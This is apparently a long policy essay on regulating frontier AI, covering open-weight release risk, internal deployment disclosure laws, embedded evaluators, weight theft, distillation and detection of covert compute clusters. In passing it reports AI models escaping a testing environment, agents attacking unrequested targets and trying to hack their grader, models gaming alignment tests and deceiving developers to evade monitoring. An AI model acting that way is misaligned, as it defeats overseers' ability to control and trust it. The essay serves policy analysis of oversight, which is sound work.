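### How much danger a release adds

The loss of control matters less if people could already do the same harm by other means. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate should concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Their framework has six steps:

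1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that writes fluent fraudulent emails, for example, adds little danger if criminals can already write convincing ones and spam filters catch both kinds equally well. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They thought people disagreed partly because each study had covered only some of the steps and made different assumptions.

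Evidence about hacking has since become much stronger. By July 2026, an open model had completed a simulated attack on a company network. In December, AISI found that Moonshot's next model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with better security (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the hardest network that AISI tried. Open models can also be very cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long attempt on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model. A lack of evidence that open models can carry out serious attacks is no longer a plausible reason to dismiss the fourth step.

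Choosing what to compare an open model with has become harder, though. Moonshot defended the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by arguing that it was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This comparison leaves out closed developers' ability to monitor and ban their users. A criminal who keeps losing access to closed services may gain a lot from a slightly weaker model that nobody can take away.

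Another problem with comparing each open model with the previous one is that a series of releases could each pass the test while together adding a great deal of risk. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", which might look like a tolerable increase. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, people already had its abilities, so its successor had to meet an easier standard. A regulator who uses marginal risk should therefore also set a level of ability that no open model may exceed without special safeguards, or measure the total change over a year or two.

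None of this shows how much harm open models cause. Tests in simulated networks provide little evidence about the third and fifth steps, which concern defences. Moonshot argues that defenders benefit too, for example by using an open model to check old code that rarely gets a security review. That's reasonable, but hospitals and small businesses may take a long time to make repairs that a model can suggest in minutes.

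### Two safety methods for open models

Because a regulator can do so little after release, safeguards have to be built into the weights or into the decision to publish them. One method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data so the model never learns it. Training a model to refuse is a weaker safeguard because the model still has the knowledge, and someone can recover it by removing the refusals.

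For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They searched for suspicious terms, then had a classifier judge the flagged documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach the missing material back, for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about biological threats. That was more than ten times the resistance achieved by earlier methods, which adjusted a model after its main training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for instance through a search tool.

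Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro had a weaker effect. The company filtered two later stages of training and kept the ordinary programming tasks. According to Maier, a version without this filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of the ability to write attacks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is not exact, because Moonshot filtered only part of the training. But hacking is also plausibly harder to filter than specialised facts about pathogens, which a developer can leave out and lose little else, because good programmers need much of the same knowledge of software that hackers do.

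The other method is to test the most dangerous version of a model that outsiders are likely to make. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. After this training, the model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

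This is a better basis for a release decision than a test of the version the developer intends people to use, and a regulator could reasonably require it. It is still only an estimate, because outsiders have years to improve a published model and can combine it with tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models is also a moving standard, since a competitor's careless release makes the next release look safer.

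### A danger discovered after a month

Suppose an open-weight model has been available for a month when researchers discover that it can reliably break into software that many hospitals use. The regulator can ask the developer to withdraw the model, hosting sites to delete it, and cloud companies to stop running it. Most businesses would comply. Criminals who had already downloaded the weights would keep them, and would learn from a public warning that they had something valuable. It might be better to tell the software's makers quietly, help hospitals install repairs, and announce the withdrawal afterwards. This works because software can be repaired, but there might be no equivalent repair if the model helped people make a weapon.

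Regulators have a much easier task if the model has a defect that its users don't want. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment in August 2026, weeks after Moonshot published its weights. Most people who run a model would prefer one that doesn't escape, so a corrected version could remove much of the risk even though nobody can force them to install it. Open weights also let independent researchers reproduce the fault and check whether the correction works.

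If the dangerous model is closed, the company can block the relevant requests, restrict the service to trusted customers or switch it off, possibly on the same day. If it has kept records, it can also look for customers who used the dangerous ability in the previous month. A government can force a company to act. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) describes an American export restriction in June 2026 as effectively banning Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These powers depend on the company or a regulator learning of the danger, which may take longer when few outsiders can examine the model. They also fail if someone has stolen the weights.

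Withdrawing a closed model achieves less when an open one can do nearly the same things. Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June, while the industry was still reacting to the restriction on Fable 5, and released the weights three days later. In CAISI's tests, it performed well below the strongest closed models at hacking, so it would have been only a partial substitute for anyone who wanted a closed model for that purpose.

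## What regulators can see inside a closed company

A regulator can easily find a known company that keeps its model's weights private, and can order that company to change or shut down the model for every customer.

The legal power to give such orders is patchier. The American action against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was an export restriction, and Congress has passed no general law for switching off a model. Senator John Kennedy planned a "kill switch" bill in September, but there was no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The European Commission has a clearer power under the AI Act, which lets it make a developer restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

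Regulators find closed models harder to examine than open ones, because they learn about a company's strongest models only if the company discloses them, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

### Models that only the company uses

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model it has not released. Employees might have the model write software, design experiments or look for mistakes in other models. Most released models were first used this way for some time, and some models are never released.

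Internal deployment matters most when the work is AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this recursive self-improvement and warns that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. A company that uses a new model for AI research benefits from it before any customer does, and the model may have helped build its successor by the time outsiders first test it.

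A model can also do harm without any customers, and screening customers does not prevent this. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was more likely to lead to a catastrophe through the company's internal use than through outside use. That is plausible, because a model that works on a company's code and training systems has opportunities that a customer's chatbot lacks. The report assesses Claude Mythos 5 together with a model identified only as "Model 2". Amodei's essay describes an incident earlier in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

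A discovery in October 2026 shows how much outsiders depend on a closed company for information. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some way of setting *n* variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps, and a standard hypothesis in computer science held that every method must take exponential time. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) disproved the hypothesis by giving a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. The public learned of the discovery because Anthropic chose to publish it later that month.

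The 3-SAT result is not dangerous in itself, but a company could just as easily find something that is. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that kept such findings to itself would leave everyone else using weak encryption without knowing it.

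### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. When they deploy a model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of it. The law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so developers need not publish the report while the model remains internal.

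SB 53 gives officials a limited view of this earlier period. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company chooses the tests, writes the summary and needs no permission to start using the model. A new model could easily do weeks of AI research before the office hears about it.

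Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California, normally within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a company that caught a foreign government copying its best model would have no duty to report it under this rule unless the theft had hurt someone. The law handles deception better. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, while a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left such deception out.

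New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. As in California, developers don't have to publish a report on a model until they release it, so the public can remain unaware of a model used only internally.

The EU AI Act applies earlier in development. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to assess these risks throughout a model's life and to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report by the time the model goes on the market. They also promise to report theft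 of the weights within days, even if no one has been harmed.

But the Act regulates products on the European market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, and its preamble exempts some purely internal processes. A company that trained a model in California, used it there to do AI research and never offered it in Europe might have no obligations to the Commission. The legislators' focus on release made sense when models affected the world mostly through their customers, but it is poorly suited to a model used mainly to build other models.

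### Evaluators inside the company

Companies have started to let a few outsiders see more than the law requires. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord now has deadlines: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and standards for control and board reviews are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

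Anthropic has gone further by giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some details would help criminals and others are commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Amodei wants evaluators to examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, and to check whether the company keeps its promises.

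Evaluators who work beside a company's staff should be a real improvement on reports that companies write about themselves, because they can ask about whatever the company left out. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights.

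Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. If she is right, embedded evaluators can establish that a company tested a model for three weeks before using it, but will have much more trouble establishing whether the tests made it safe. Confirming that the testing happened is still useful, because a rule about waiting or testing is worthless if nobody can tell whether companies follow it.

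### Three bills and Amodei's plan

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to make parts of this compulsory. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with duties that depended on the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version, which was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create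 a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, does the most to regulate internal deployment. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions that harmed a third party. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately,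 though most other measures would take 18 months to start.

Amodei published his own outline on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as public release.
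- Embedded evaluators would have roughly the access that employees have.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast abilities advance across the whole industry.

This plan and the SAFE AI draft both close the gap left by release-based laws, because their duties begin while the model is still private. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for decisions to block a model, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily and in secret. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets a new model do research aimed at improving later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for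 the law.

A waiting period needs a verifiable start date. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang, who posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers file a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. The auditor doesn't need to hold the weights, and if the company later substitutes a different version, the fingerprint will not match. After filing, the company could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The period would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90.

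A hash proves which version the company filed, but it can't reveal a version the company never filed. Somebody would still have to compare the filings with what was running on the company's machines, and an embedded evaluator would be well suited to that. The threshold is also awkward, because the wait would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it. The developer would make the first judgement about whether a model met that threshold, and would face a penalty if the judgement turned out to be wrong.

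### Concentrated power and captured regulators

Even a well-supervised closed industry leaves a few companies in charge of a very useful technology. They decide who may use their models, at what price and for what purposes. Internal deployment adds to this power, because a company can sell a good model and keep a better one for its own research. Critics of closed AI also fear regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The agency depends on the companies for information and often for staff, and the companies can ask for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

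Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei's first essay that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since limiting every company's pace of development tends to keep the leader ahead.

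Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. A draft bill leaked from the company in the autumn, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) did not think it clearly better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted only to shield itself would have little reason to propose either of these, or to let officials block its training.

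The main reply to the objection is that a few firms are much easier to supervise than many. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories at issue in the United States debate and suggests that, at this scale, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. But it also warns that a testing requirement will be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools.

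Supervisors can also lose their independence. Amodei offers banking as a precedent, because bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. That precedent is mixed, since the finance professor David Beim found in a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. Politicians can also put pressure on supervisors. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to one of its offices.

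The reply is therefore right about examination but mostly doesn't answer the complaint about power, because an agency may know exactly what a company's best model can do and still have no say over who benefits from it. Regulatory capture is easier to address. If evaluators publish their findings, states can pass stricter laws, and victims can sue, then a company has to win over several institutions at once, which is harder than winning over one agency.

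### How closed models leak

Everything a regulator can do through the company assumes that the company has the only copy of the model's weights, but an employee or an intruder may steal them. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. Nevo and colleagues thought that stopping the most capable state attackers would take security measures that did not yet exist. Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better, though Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

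A stolen model is worse for a regulator than an open one in some respects. The thief gets a permanent copy, just as anyone who downloads an open model does, but researchers and defenders do not, and the authorities may not know about the theft.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It lets a developer copy much of a stronger model's skill without breaking into the company's systems or seeing the model's weights or original training data. The copy is incomplete because the new model learns only from the answers, and it may not refuse the requests that the original refuses.

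On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). The practice is indeed common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, but those contract terms are hard to enforce against a company in another country.

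People who follow the subject disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If it is the main reason, American companies could slow the spread of open Chinese models by policing their customers better, and the crackdown Amodei has called for would achieve a lot. A crackdown would not delay Chinese developers much if they could have made most of the progress without distillation.

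The surest way for a company to protect a model from distillation is to offer it to nobody outside the company. That would protect the company's lead, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act regulate models least when they are kept inside the company.

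## Whether a secret AI project could stay hidden

A regulator can question a closed company only if it knows the company exists and roughly how much it is building. McGinnis expected that regulators often would not know. He called verification of a worldwide ban on AI research "a nonstarter", and doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, "at least at current levels of technology".

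This was a fair description of the field in 2010. Two years later AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks, took less than a week to train on two gaming graphics cards. McGinnis was also writing about research, and people can still have good ideas about AI in a garage, though they could not train a frontier model there.

### What a hidden cluster would need

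The first difficulty is getting the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today. A secret project therefore has to get its chips, directly or indirectly, from the same makers as everyone else. Most finished chips also go to a few owners. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

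To compare different chips, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the peak speed of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, counts as two. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has 1.475 million, and its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts.

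Suppose a secret project had 100,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the leading data centres had in mid-2024. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 and for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, both work out at a little over 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the computing equipment would draw

100,000 × 0.8 kW = 80 MW.

Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the site's power demand, bringing the total to roughly 100–120 MW, around an eighth of what the city of San Diego uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that actual H100s, which are older and less efficient, would need about 130 MW.

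Epoch estimates the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, the hidden cluster would cost $5 billion. The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the project would need 0.5% of them. The share would be smaller now because the stock has grown.

Such a cluster could do serious work. Epoch estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which made it one of the largest training runs of 2025. If each H100-equivalent sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the hidden cluster could repeat it in

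5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. The same arithmetic gives rough figures for smaller projects. The last column shows how long each would take to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act:

| H100-equivalents | Power for the site | Cost | Share of end-2025 stock | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–120 MW | $5 billion | 0.5% | 3 days |
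| 10,000 | 10–12 MW | $500 million | 0.05% | 29 days |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | $50 million | 0.005% | 9.5 months |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | $5 million | 0.0005% | 8 years |

A rich college, which is McGinnis's standard, could afford 1,000 H100-equivalents and, given enough time, train a model that crosses the EU threshold. But that model would use a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Following the chips

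The most direct way to find a hidden cluster is to account for every chip. A chip registry records the location and owner of each AI chip above a certain speed. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, argues that the United States could start one without waiting for other countries. US intelligence agencies could look for foreign data centres, and the Defense Production Act probably lets officials demand information about domestic chips from companies. Marsh wants this done soon, because there are more chips to trace every year and China is making more of its own.

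A registry works well for new chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory to the data centre, but less well for the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would limit the largest possible hidden cluster to around a million H100-equivalents, which is still enough for ten projects like the one above. Even when regulators know who owns a chip, they may not know which building it is in.

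Smuggling shows how much sales records can miss. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Public allegations alone cover nearly 300,000, though courts have not yet ruled on most of them.

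Trade statistics suggest the same thing. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that public documents mention by name. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume, which must be true if Epoch is even roughly right.

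This is good evidence that very large numbers of chips can disappear from official view, but weaker evidence that AI projects can be hidden. A smuggled chip may well end up in the data centre of a well-known Chinese company, where its presence breaks American export law but is no secret from Beijing. Outsiders are unsure even how much computing power China has in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but expresses confidence in that figure only to within a factor of ten.

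### Looking for the building

A large data centre is hard to disguise because it has to get rid of so much heat. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, building permits and satellite images, then often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80% of the power estimates in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

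Koopmanschap and Barten explain why smaller sites are harder to detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one looks odd on a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

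Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test by Joshua Clymer, whose program for recognising data centres in satellite images identified every one above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that their 10 MW figure relies on this single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Epoch warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find. The two claims are compatible, because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than knowing which part of a country to photograph. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's admission that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news story, rumour or database.

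Electricity records offer another check, because a data centre, unlike an office or a shop, draws nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and 10 MW is not unusual for any of them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that power use cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for the method.

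A government hiding a site from foreigners has further options that a company hiding from its own government lacks. It can refuse access to its electricity records and close its airspace to surveillance aircraft, though not to satellites. It could also generate power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which would be enough for the 100,000-chip cluster.

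### People and inspections

A secret AI project needs people to design the site, install the chips and train the model, and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have spies, whistleblower channels and interviews in place within a year. Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also monitor where AI researchers work, since a group of well-known specialists who all stop publishing would be worth investigating. These methods can expose a site that looks ordinary from above. They are less useful against small projects, which employ fewer people, and against states that punish informants severely.

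Suppliers are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a data centre contains many specialised parts besides its chips, so the companies that sell these parts may know about an undeclared site. If a treaty allowed it, inspectors could then visit suspicious sites. They could also check data centres against their design plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants, which could reveal a hidden room full of undeclared chips. But inspectors need a reason to choose one building among thousands, and the owner's government has to let them in.

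### Secret work in a known data centre

A secret project may not need its own building. Epoch estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A company of OpenAI's size could therefore train an undeclared model in a publicly known data centre, and satellite images would not reveal it.

Regulators would need to know what the chips are doing. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power, and governments can require them to check customers' identities. Ansari reports that programs using such data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested these programs on customers who try to disguise their work, and a customer can divide a job among several providers. Cloud records also don't cover chips that a developer owns.

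The more ambitious idea is attestation, in which the chip provides evidence of what it has done. It might count its operations and sign the total with a cryptographic key, so that an inspector could detect a false report. H100s already contain counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. A better design would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if work began now, attestation would not cover most chips until about 2032 at the earliest, and a project that had hoarded older chips could keep using them.

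Until then, inspectors could repeat a sample of the work a company declares and check that the results match. This would catch false declarations, but only about chips the inspectors know of.

### How much could escape notice

Published estimates mostly cover how large a hidden project could be, rather than how likely it is to be caught. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if their owners don't try to hide them. They cannot rule out that an owner who actively hides a site could conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

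The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, estimates with 80% confidence that China could secretly divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before an agreement with the United States. The estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that both governments are competent and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of cheating. That share of the world's stock at the end of 2025 is roughly 20,000–280,000 H100-equivalents. The project's median for its own scenario is 1.5 million, because the world has many more chips by then. The team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

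Epoch's work on smuggling assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted compute, with a central guess of 25% that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If a project needed ten illegal purchases, each with an independent 25% chance of exposure, all ten would go undetected only about 6% of the time. Real purchases are not independent, so the true chance of escaping detection could be much higher. Still, a large project that needs many purchases is more likely to be exposed than a small one that may need only one.

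### Projects that need few chips

All these methods look for signs of large-scale computing, so they are of little use against a project that starts from downloaded weights, because someone else has already done the expensive training in public. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 35 H100s. Running the model needs some extra memory, but 100 H100s should be plenty, and they would fit in the container with the ordinary air conditioning. Fine-tuning a smaller open model takes even less hardware. A group that removes a model's safeguards this way has no unusual building or electricity bill for an inspector to find.

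Developers may also learn to train large models without a large site. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described a Google DeepMind method that cut the communication needed between distant data centres by a factor of about 100. Such methods might let a project spread 100,000 H100-equivalents over a hundred sites, each with a cooling system no more conspicuous than a hospital's. The project would still have to buy 0.5% of the world's supply of AI chips and hire staff in a hundred places, so dispersal would hide it from satellites much more easily than from a chip registry.

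Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips a project has to buy. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as compute needs fall, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of a verification system to fail. Some researchers therefore want to restrict the research as well as the hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including some aimed at covert projects, and names loss of privacy as one of the drawbacks. Restricting research brings back McGinnis's original difficulty, because enforcement would then depend on detecting a few people with an idea.

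His claim that AI is easy to hide fits projects with up to about 1,000 H100-equivalents, including those of nearly everyone who modifies or runs an open model. Between 10,000 and 100,000, the claim is plausible mainly for a state that controls its own airspace, power supply and press. A private company could hardly hide a cluster of that size from its own government for long. A project on the scale of today's leading developers would be very hard for anyone to conceal, unless it ran inside a data centre that the authorities knew about but had never inspected.

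## Whether openness makes developers race and neglect safety

Regulators have less to do if developers take care voluntarily. Some critics of open development think it makes developers neglect safety, because a developer that shares its methods gives up the lead that would have let it slow down and test. This argument applies mainly to published research and code, which help a rival build the next system, and less to published weights.

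### The quarrel over OpenAI's founding

When OpenAI started in December 2015, its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, promised to make its work available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether that would also empower someone malicious. Altman answered that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

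The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that the greater danger was a superhuman AI that nobody controlled. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only if she has better researchers. But if she publishes their discoveries, Dr. Amoral can use them to switch on a machine while she is still testing hers. Openness therefore risks pushing every developer to move as fast as the most careless one.

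Alexander's argument depended on AI being hard to control and improving very suddenly, perhaps going from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in a month. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow and control was easy. AI has not improved that suddenly so far, and companies and governments have had years to react. But the final stage could still be fast if AI does more of the research, which Amodei says is already happening.

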